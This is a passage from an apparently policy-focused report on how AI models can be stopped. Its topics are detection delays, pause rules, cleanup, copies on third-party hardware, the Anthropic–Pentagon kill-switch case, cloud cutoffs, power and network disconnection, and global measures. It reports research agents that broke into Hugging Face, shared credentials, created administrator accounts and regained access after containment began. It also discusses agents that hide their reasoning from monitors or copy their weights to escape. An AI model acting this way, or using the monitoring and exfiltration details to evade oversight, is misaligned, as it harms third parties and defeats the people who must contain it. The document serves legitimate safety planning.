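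OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended. By then, Hugging Face had announced its own incident, which is the sign of failed monitoring given in the first row of the ladder table. The first containment measures followed within about a day. Better power switches or a register of data centres would not have shortened the delay before detection, because OpenAI already knew where its models were running.

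Three days after the first measures, OpenAI staff reported that the whole model family had stopped. Six days after that, the company found a version they had missed. That version had little traffic, so looking for busy servers would probably not have revealed it. To confirm a shutdown, staff need a complete list of the model's saved versions and where each one is running.

Stopping a model may be harder in research than in a public service. In June, Anthropic could make requests fail for customers everywhere by blocking one model name. Researchers often keep many versions of a model and run them on different systems, so no single block covers them all.

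### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. Its monitoring software examines the models' written reasoning and their actions for signs of deception, attempts to bypass security, and other harmful behaviour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. For the most serious alerts, the system pages people at any hour who can end the experiment.

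A separate 30-minute limit applies to the decision whether to pause. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within that time that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule was not in place on 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

If staff used all the time in both limits, an agent could continue for an hour after the software first found a problem. At 200 tokens a second, which one server can reach with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could write 720,000 tokens in that time. In the July incident, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and 26 minutes later they had shared credentials for its systems with other agents. They first ran commands on its servers about 11 hours after that. If the first alert had come at 04:38, a pause one hour later would have prevented the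 commands but not the sharing of credentials.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, leaving plenty of time to respond. But the company made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done. An agent that behaves differently or hides its reasoning might not trigger an alarm so early.

OpenAI is also developing a system that would end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This resembles the safety systems already used in refineries and chemical plants, which, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions. Those systems can use measurements such as pressure, but an AI monitor has to judge whether an agent's behaviour is harmful, so false alarms are likely to be a bigger problem. A false alarm does little harm when it interrupts an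 internal test that staff can run again, but an automatic shutdown of a public model could disrupt hospitals and businesses.

OpenAI is also making changes to address gaps that the July incident exposed. It is building tools to stop all tests of a particular type, or all tests that use a particular agent, across the company. It also plans to define more clearly who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

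### What an agent leaves behind

Stopping inference prevents an agent from choosing new actions, but it does not end programs the agent has already started on other computers or close accounts it has opened. A scheduled program can keep copying files for months without the model, and a rented server stays on as long as somebody pays for it.

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff therefore had to clean up the company's systems as well as stop the tests. They shut down six sets of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. They also began to rebuild the affected computer cluster.

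Agents can use what an earlier agent leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier activity in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping only the original research model would have left this access available to them.

To find everything, investigators need logs of what each agent did. Stopping inference first also helps, because the agent then can't create new accounts while staff remove the old ones. The developer can search its own systems but depends on other companies to search theirs. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

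An agent could also copy its own weights to another computer and keep running there after all the developer's servers had stopped.

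## Stopping copies on hardware the developer does not control

When a copy of a model runs on somebody else's hardware, the developer needs the owner's help to stop it. How much help the developer can expect depends on how the copy got there.

### Who has the switch

| Copy | Who can stop it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model offered through another company's cloud | The cloud company | Ask the company to revoke access, and enforce the contract |
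| Weights licensed to a customer | The customer, or the company that owns its servers | End the licence, sue, withhold new versions |
| Model inside a closed government network | The government, its contractor or its cloud provider | Withhold new versions, offer help with removal |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Each person or company that runs a copy, or their hosting company | Close its own service, ask download sites to remove the file, warn users |
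| Stolen weights | The thief, or the owner of the hardware the thief uses | Report the theft, help investigators recognise the model |

A cloud company that sells access to a model has a contract with the developer and good commercial reasons to cooperate, as AWS did when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5.

A customer that licenses the weights runs them on its own servers, so the developer can't stop the program just by ending the licence. The developer could supply software that stops running without a valid licence, but that only helps if the customer can't load the weights into another program.

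Every copy of an open-weight model has a separate owner. If DeepSeek wanted to withdraw R1, it could close its own service and ask Hugging Face to delete the file. That would stop new downloads from one site, but anyone who already had the file could keep running it and pass it on.

Stolen copies are harder to stop because the developer may not know where they are. But a hosting company has much stronger grounds to cut off a customer who runs a stolen model than one who runs an open model legally. If an employee of a licensed customer leaks the weights, the customer can shut down its own servers but not the leaked copies.

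### Whether Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in court about who controls a model inside a government network. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One partner, the defence software company Palantir, hosted Claude inside secure military networks (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

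The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk.

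Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, justified the designation in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of military operations. Government lawyers told the California court in March that the company might also alter the model beforehand, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026). Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* quotes Michael raising the possibility in February that the model might work out what its users were doing during a mission and stop working.

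Each of these scenarios needs a different kind of control. Anthropic would need remote access to a running model to disable it, but could change the model's behaviour beforehand just by training it differently. A model may also refuse a task because of its training, even if nobody at the company decides to stop it. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

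Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, told the court in March that the company had no back door or remote kill switch. Its staff could not log into the Pentagon's systems to change or disable a model during an operation, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic repeated these denials on 22 April in its opening brief to a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Miller and Swift's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026). The 96-page brief also addressed questions from the judges, according to WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

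The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence, and Judge Rita Lin of the California court treated these points as undisputed in August:

- Anthropic only supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a contractor.
- Once the model is running there, it does not change, and Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down.
- Anthropic can't see the prompts. Claude Gov includes a tool that records risk scores, but the company can't read the scores and the tool can't intervene.
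- An update means training a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the Pentagon approves it.
- The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

If one of these copies had started to behave dangerously, Anthropic would probably not have noticed. It also could not have stopped the copy, because a closed network keeps outsiders, including the developer in this case, from interfering with the model. Staff at the Pentagon, Palantir or the cloud provider would have had to act.

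### The two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under one of two supply chain laws was unlawful. She also wrote that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access.

The appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the argument about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the possibility that heavily restricted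 models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

The two courts' findings are compatible on the technical question. Anthropic had no control over the copy that was already running but a great deal of control over the next one. A developer in this position can pressure a customer over months, as the customer's model falls behind newer ones, but it can't stop an emergency that lasts an hour.

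The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk under the law because of what it does to a product, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for technology companies that want to work with the national security agencies. If CCIA is right, developers may also become reluctant to keep any control over models they supply to governments, including controls meant for safety.

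On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### Minutes to swap, months to replace

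Swapping one model for another takes minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that it is simple. Everything built around the model takes much longer to change. Staff have to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needs security approval before it can enter a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

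Users also have to adjust. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will trust the replacement too much at first. They may keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss new ones.

Defense One's sources predicted in February that replacing Claude would take from three months to a year or more. Operators would have to rearrange the data they fed into the model, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacement worked as expected.

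In early March, the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that Palantir's system, Maven, had switched months earlier. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

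The process took just over seven months from Trump's order. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir is a contractor with an interest in saying so, and an orderly seven-month change is little evidence of what a sudden one would do.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. On the day of the order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it by 3 March. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. A customer can therefore stop using a model within days if it is willing to manage without one.

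The Pentagon kept Claude running because it still needed the model. In an emergency, its staff could presumably have stopped Claude much sooner, though they would have lost the tool for a while. According to Kahn, Claude mainly summarised information and had no connection to weapons, so a sudden stop would probably have slowed analysts down rather than left a weapon without control. Stopping a model that ran equipment directly would be riskier.

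Michael has since called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, mainly because one company might fall behind its rivals. Having several approved models also makes it easier to shut one down.

### Whether cloud companies cut off their customers

If a customer won't stop a model, the cloud company that rents them the servers may be able to. Cloud companies have cut off customers before, and three well-known cases give some idea of how quickly the companies act and what the customers do next, though none involved a dangerous model.

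| Case | Who decided | How fast | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, January 2021 | Amazon | About a day after giving notice | Returned with another host after five weeks |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, apparently because of EU sanctions | About four days after the sanctions | Sued and turned to an Indian email provider. Microsoft restored service after about a week |
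| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft, after an internal review | 50 days after a press investigation | Reportedly moved its data before the cutoff |

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon told Parler that it had failed to remove posts encouraging violence and that AWS would suspend its account at the end of the next day. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

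Nayara is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams messaging because of sanctions that India had not imposed. Nayara sued in an Indian court, and Microsoft restored the services while the case was pending. A cloud company may therefore apply foreign rules to a customer in another country, but the customer can challenge the decision in court.

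In August 2025, the Guardian and two partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September. The company said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article.

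Cloud companies can therefore act within a day when they are sure of their reasons, but an investigation can take weeks. The cutoffs did not stop the customers for long. Parler took five weeks to find and set up a new host, and it needed far more than one server. Someone who wants to run one copy of R1 needs only one suitable server, which many companies rent out.

Giving a customer the usual notice and chance to move its data would also be dangerous if the customer were running a harmful model. Amazon gave Parler notice and offered to preserve its data so that Parler could move elsewhere. In one day, a customer could copy R1's weights out 16 times at 1 Gbit/s. A cloud company that wants to stop a dangerous copy should cut the connection without notice, lock the files and keep them for investigators. It should also warn other cloud companies, because the customer will probably open an account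 with one of them next.

### Finding a running copy

None of this helps if nobody knows where the copy is. An investigation will often start with the victim's logs, which contain the internet address an attack came from. The address leads to a hosting company, and that company's records lead to an account and a server. The server may only be passing on commands from a model running elsewhere, in which case investigators have to repeat the process.

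**Billing and customer checks.** A cloud company knows who rents its accelerators, how they pay and how heavily they use the chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, a server with eight H100s costs $384 a day, or about $11,500 a month. Many ordinary businesses spend that much, so the amount alone is not suspicious. An unverified customer or payments that don't match the stated business would be better reasons to investigate. If someone hijacks a customer's account, that customer may be the first to notice, from the bill. When a company rents servers from one firm and sublets them to others, investigators need records from both the company and the firm.

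A cloud company's records show that a customer is using accelerators, but usually not which model is running. To find out, the company would have to inspect the customer's files or memory, which may require a court order or a clause in the contract. It could compare the customer's files with those of a stolen model, but even if they didn't match, the customer could be running a compressed version, which is a different file.

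The two H100 servers that can run R1 use roughly as much power as 18 average American homes. A utility might notice that much at a private house but not at an office building or data centre. Power records are far more useful for finding large operations.

**Network traffic.** Even a fully loaded decode server at DeepSeek sent out less data than a typical video stream, so investigators learn more from where traffic goes than from how much there is. The transfer of the model's weights is easier to detect because the file is so large, but people also download files of that size for legitimate reasons. If a model is spread over several sites, its machines must communicate for every token, so finding one machine can lead investigators to the others.

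Manufacturers, exporters and large buyers keep records of where accelerators went. These records can provide a list of sites worth checking, although smuggled and resold chips may be missing from it. The records don't show what a chip is running.

**Help from other governments.** If the server is abroad, investigators usually need the local authorities to seize it or demand records. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, must keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent requests. Russia and China are not members. Even between members, the contact point only gets the request to the local authorities quickly, and they still have to agree to act.

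These methods work best together. For example, an investigator might find 50 buildings with unusual power use in a utility's records, then learn from chip records that only three of them have accelerators. Finding one copy doesn't rule out others, so the search has to continue after the first server is shut down.

### RAND's exercise on rogue agents

The search becomes much harder if the model makes new copies while people are looking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models succeeded in about 60 percent of its simplified tests of the skills needed for self-replication, up from 5 percent two years earlier. It thought success in real conditions was unlikely at the time. These results predate the far more capable models of late 2026.

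RAND, a US research organisation, has explored how a government might respond to AI agents that have already spread. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior national security officials. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and the participants had to recommend a response to the US president.

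Participants found it hard to decide who was responsible for the attack. It might have come from China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If officials wrongly blamed another government, they could lose its help in finding servers on its territory.

Many participants also thought that current capabilities would not be enough. They said that if the attacker really was a rogue agent, it had already spread through so many computer systems that an effective response might be nearly impossible. Even a worldwide internet shutdown would not stop programs already running on those machines.

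The exercise is evidence of what officials might find difficult, not of how likely such an attack is. It is weaker evidence about incidents caught early, because the scenario assumed that the agents had spread widely before anyone responded. *Infinite Potential* lists three priorities from the discussions: analysing AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, making critical infrastructure more resilient, and writing a detailed response plan before a crisis. For copies on other people's hardware, such a plan would need the names of people at cloud companies and foreign agencies who can act at any hour, and an agreement with them on what evidence they need before switching off a server.

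## Cutting electricity and network connections

If neither the developer nor the owner of the hardware stops a model, an authority can try to cut the site's electricity or network connections from outside. Both are last resorts because they affect everyone else who uses the site. They are also difficult because data centres have backup power and spare network connections to keep them running after a single failure.

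### When an authority would want a power cut

Colgan and colleagues describe a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that investigators can identify. They reason that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened, so it is harder to say what would happen in a smaller emergency.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's secret weights, adapts the model for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer has no control over the agent or the servers, and nobody has a complete list of the accounts the agent has created.

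Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut power to an AI agent's hardware fast enough to stop it. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, and cutting grid power would be a weak fallback at best. The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's hardware, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. An agent that can move to other hardware faster than people can detect it and issue an order would probably survive a power cut.

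In this example, it would be simpler for the company that runs the shared data centre to unplug the firm's servers. Cutting the grid supply makes sense only if that company refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large data centre through a substation, which lowers the voltage. It then passes through the building's main switches, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the racks to each server. A UPS typically consists of batteries and electronics that take over as soon as the incoming voltage drops.

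In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens when the grid supply falters. A switch operates in a fraction of one 17 ms cycle of the mains current. Batteries then supply the computers while the generators start, so the computers keep running.

*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three designs for backup power in data centres. Some data centres have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), while others put a unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. The third design uses a spinning flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts.

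The times in the table are typical values and differ from site to site.

| Backup source | Takes over | Lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | immediately | minutes | the charge runs out |
| Flywheel | immediately | seconds | the flywheel slows down, unless the diesel engine has started |
| Diesel generators | within about a minute | a day or more, longer with deliveries | fuel runs out, or someone disables them |
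| On-site gas power plant | may already be running | as long as gas arrives | someone closes the gas supply or shuts down the plant |

Gottlieb, citing Virginia's environment department, reports in the online newsletter *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that a fire at a substation in Loudoun County caused an outage in the summer of 2025. The data centres it served used backup power for several days.

Fuel is a much bigger constraint for large sites. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, so powering and cooling the two H100 servers that can run R1 would take about 160 litres a day. A 1.1-gigawatt site such as New Carlisle would need nearly 8 million litres a day if it ran entirely on diesel. An authority that could block fuel deliveries would have much more power over a huge site than over two servers in an office building.

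Cutting the grid supply doesn't stop the chips at first, because batteries and generators on the data centre's side of the cut keep them running. To stop the chips immediately, someone has to disconnect them after the point where backup power joins the circuit. Rack batteries may keep running for a few minutes even after a whole room is switched off. Many servers also have two power supplies on separate circuits, and both have to be off.

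Somebody therefore has to act inside the building, where they could also unplug just the relevant servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using cameras or physical inspections to check that the servers are unplugged. To check that a whole site is off, inspectors could measure its power draw, account for its generators and perhaps use thermal imaging. The paper also advises against putting AI chips in the same data centre as other important computing, since unplugging the site would stop both.

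*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the law of interrupting AI agents, warns that a sudden power cut may corrupt logs needed as evidence and does not undo an agent's effects on the outside world. The weights stay on the site's drives, so the model may restart when the power returns.

### Two grid faults in northern Virginia

The best evidence of how data centres respond to grid trouble comes from two accidents in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In both accidents, the data centres switched themselves to backup power while the grid could still supply them.

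At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt power line failed. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to switch the line back on, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting no more than 66 ms. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centres at about 70.

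NERC found that the utilities' equipment had not disconnected any of this load. Many of the data centres had controls that count voltage dips and typically switch the site to backup power after three within a minute. It then stays on backup until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The accident on 22 July 2026 was larger. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* gives preliminary findings from both Wharton (2026) and Dominion Energy, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its fitting, which had apparently overheated because its bolts were badly tightened. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW of load disconnected in response. The grid operator, PJM, puts the total at about 3,800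 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two figures, perhaps because some load had already returned.

| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that switched to backup | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Highest grid frequency (normally 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time for the grid to recover | about 4 minutes for frequency | within 9 minutes for the balance of supply and demand |
| Time before the load returned | hours for most of it | within 30 minutes |
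| Source | NERC | Wharton |

The 2026 event was the largest of its kind that PJM had experienced. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM says the grid suffered no significant reliability problems, although its operators had to reduce generation quickly and lower the voltage.

By Savalia's account, the equipment inside the data centres worked as designed. A model running there would probably have kept running without interruption. The 2024 accident also shows that many large sites can run on backup power for hours at the same time. Neither accident shows how the sites would perform during a deliberate cut lasting several days.

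### Cutting power to many sites

A grid must balance supply and demand. When a large load disappears, frequency and voltage rise until power plants reduce their output. Savalia points out that plants already at their minimum output can't reduce it further. Blunt and Hiller explain that too much supply can make power plants fail and cause blackouts, just as too little can.

Cutting off many data centres at once could therefore harm people who have nothing to do with them. Dominion gives maximum loads of about 4,250 MW for the data centres around Loudoun County and 2,190 MW for those around Prince William County. Disconnecting both groups at maximum load would remove about 6,400 MW, almost 70 percent more than in July 2026.

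An authority could reduce the danger by warning the grid operator and disconnecting sites in stages. It would need to reconnect them just as carefully, because NERC warns that a large load returning too quickly can unbalance the grid. But disconnecting in stages takes time, and each cut affects the grid immediately, while the models keep running until their backup power runs out.

US officials already have some practice at taking data centres off the grid, but they do so to free up electricity for other customers, and the data centres keep computing on backup generators. The grid operator PJM (2026) told owners of backup generators in January that it had asked for a federal order requiring some of those generators to run in an emergency. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*, an order of 18 May let PJM direct data centres to use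 their generators as a last resort when rolling blackouts threatened. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorisations for PJM between May and July, and reported a similar one for another grid operator, Southwest Power Pool.

The procedures could still help in a shutdown, because they give grid operators contacts at data centres and information about the centres' generators. New reliability rules may tell operators more. The draft that Wharton presented in August would register computing sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines, while Savalia cites a draft threshold of 20 MW. DeepSeek's entire service needed only about 2.5 MW in early 2025, so either threshold would miss many sites that can run a large model.

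PJM expects NERC to propose the first rules by the end of 2026 and to add requirements in 2027 that data centres stay connected during brief faults. Those requirements should make accidents like the one in July less common, but they won't give anyone a way to switch off the computers.

### Disconnecting a site from the network

Cutting the network leaves the chips running but can stop an agent from acting outside the building. A large data centre may have several kinds of connection:

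- lines from carriers, the companies that sell access to the rest of the internet
- links to internet exchanges, where many networks meet to pass traffic to one another
- private links to the owner's other sites or to large customers
- a separate connection for managing equipment when the main network fails, sometimes over a mobile network.

Staff inside the building can unplug the equipment where these lines enter. An authority outside the building needs the cooperation of every company that provides a connection. Carriers could stop announcing routes to the site's internet addresses, so that other networks can no longer direct traffic there. But a cloud company may use the same block of addresses for many customers, and a private link may not depend on public routes.

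One missed connection matters because an agent needs very little bandwidth. An agent that writes 200 tokens a second produces about 800 bytes of text a second. A missed connection of only 1 Mbit/s could carry the output of about 150 such agents, though some of their commands would bring back far more data. Copying the 4-bit version of R1 over the same connection would take a month. A nearly complete cut can therefore prevent a large model from being copied out quickly, even if the model can still send commands.

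A fully disconnected model's remaining abilities depend largely on the location of its harness, the program that carries out its actions. If the harness is on a customer's computer elsewhere, the agent receives no further requests and can't continue. If the harness is in the same building as the model, the agent can keep working on the internal network. It could change files, interfere with logs or send messages to staff, and it might reach cooling or door controls if those are on the same network. Programs the agent has already started on outside computers keep running.

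Cutting network connections is especially effective against a model split across several sites, because disconnecting one site can stop the whole model.

If an authority plans both cuts, it should normally start with the network. After a grid cut, a site's generators could keep it running for a day or more, long enough to copy out a model's weights. R1's 8-bit weights take only an hour and a half to copy at 1 Gbit/s. Disconnecting the network first also lets investigators save logs and examine the model before anyone switches it off. Cutting power inside the building immediately would be better if the model could do serious damage on the internal network.

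### Why the option is still worth keeping

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it technically relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that exist only in data centres. If a system has spread, finding all its copies could be very difficult or impossible. Cutting electricity or network connections from outside is therefore most useful early on, when investigators know where the model is running and it can't move quickly.

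Large models with secret weights often can't move to other hardware. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 TB, would take two weeks over a connection limited to 10 Mbit/s, and running the model would then require something like a server with eight B300s. The agent in the Brown scenario might have similar difficulty moving, even though it has accounts at hundreds of organisations.

The operator may also have reasons not to act. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It's website about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off data centres that earn them money. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, a popular product, within hours, but it did so under a government order. A credible threat to disconnect a site could persuade a reluctant operator to carry out a more precise shutdown itself.

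A threat to cut a site's electricity and network connections is credible only if officials have prepared. For each large site, they would need to know every power source and network connection, how much fuel the site stores, and which hospitals or emergency services depend on its computers. Officials can't collect this information for every office with two servers, but in those offices it may be enough for someone to unplug the servers.

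### Worldwide measures

If copies of an AI have spread to many countries, cutting off individual sites may be too slow. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that the US might be able to take alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

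The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself and to keep existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to shut the internet down.

One way to cut network connections would be to withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send traffic. This would require control of nearly all the largest carriers, many of which are outside the US. Monitoring systems would probably detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

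Another option would be to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as website addresses into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible because twelve organisations operate these servers, nine of them headquartered in the US. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI might also not need the names, because it could use numerical addresses directly.

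The last option would be to physically disconnect the internet. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. Disconnecting all the exchanges would require near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer thinks this is probably infeasible unless engineers first restructure the internet so that its parts can be disconnected quickly.

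Any of these shutdowns could interrupt financial systems, public safety services, traffic control and the industrial controls that operate infrastructure. People would also lose much of their ability to coordinate a response, while the AI's existing copies kept running.

**High-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion in space can produce a pulse of radio energy that damages electronics and power grids on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The damage is therefore very uncertain, and Vermeer sees no practical way to test it without setting off a real pulse.

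One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous US would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time because the atmosphere has to recover after each one.

The pulses could knock out the electricity and communications that people need to survive and to fight the AI, while the AI might recover from protected backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met at once. If the targets are known, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better.

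**Specialised AI.** Vermeer describes programs that could spread through computer networks to fight the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", for example, would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to adapt faster than it could remove them, and they could also slow down computers that people depend on. An off-switch would make it easier to clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

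A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need advanced hacking skills and enough independence to defeat an adaptable opponent, but it would also have to stay under human control. Vermeer doubts that an AI could meet both requirements at once. The defenders might have a hardware advantage, since they could give their AI whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could.

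Vermeer rates specialised AI as more likely to work than an internet shutdown or electromagnetic pulses, and less destructive, but highly speculative. In a combined response, specialised AI could remove copies first, an internet shutdown could then slow any further spread, and electromagnetic pulses would remain the last resort.

Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore especially important. The paper assumes short notice, so governments would not have time to negotiate a response from scratch. With agreements already in place, they could coordinate local and national responses quickly and with less harm to everyone else.

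## Who may order a shutdown

Companies will usually want to see a legal order before they disconnect a paying customer or a popular product. US officials who want to issue one have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump hinted at kill switches when he said that we "always have something to stop them". But according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the law doesn't even require developers of the most powerful models to maintain a working way to stop them.

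### US powers that already exist

| Power | Who can use it | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own decision | The developer | Hours or less, once it decides | Nobody else can make the decision |
| Contract | Developer, cloud company or customer | Hours to months | Binds only the companies that signed it |
| Export-control order | Commerce Department | Takes effect immediately | Covers access by foreign nationals |
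| Court order | A judge, when somebody sues | A day or more | Needs a legal claim and a known defendant |
| Emergency powers | The president or a federal agency | Uncertain | Congress wrote them for wars and power shortages |

A developer can act fastest but may not want to. RAND's Michael Vermeer says in Hall (2026), *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff switch is probably technically trivial to make. He says companies have little incentive to use one, because a shutdown disrupts their work and helps their competitors.

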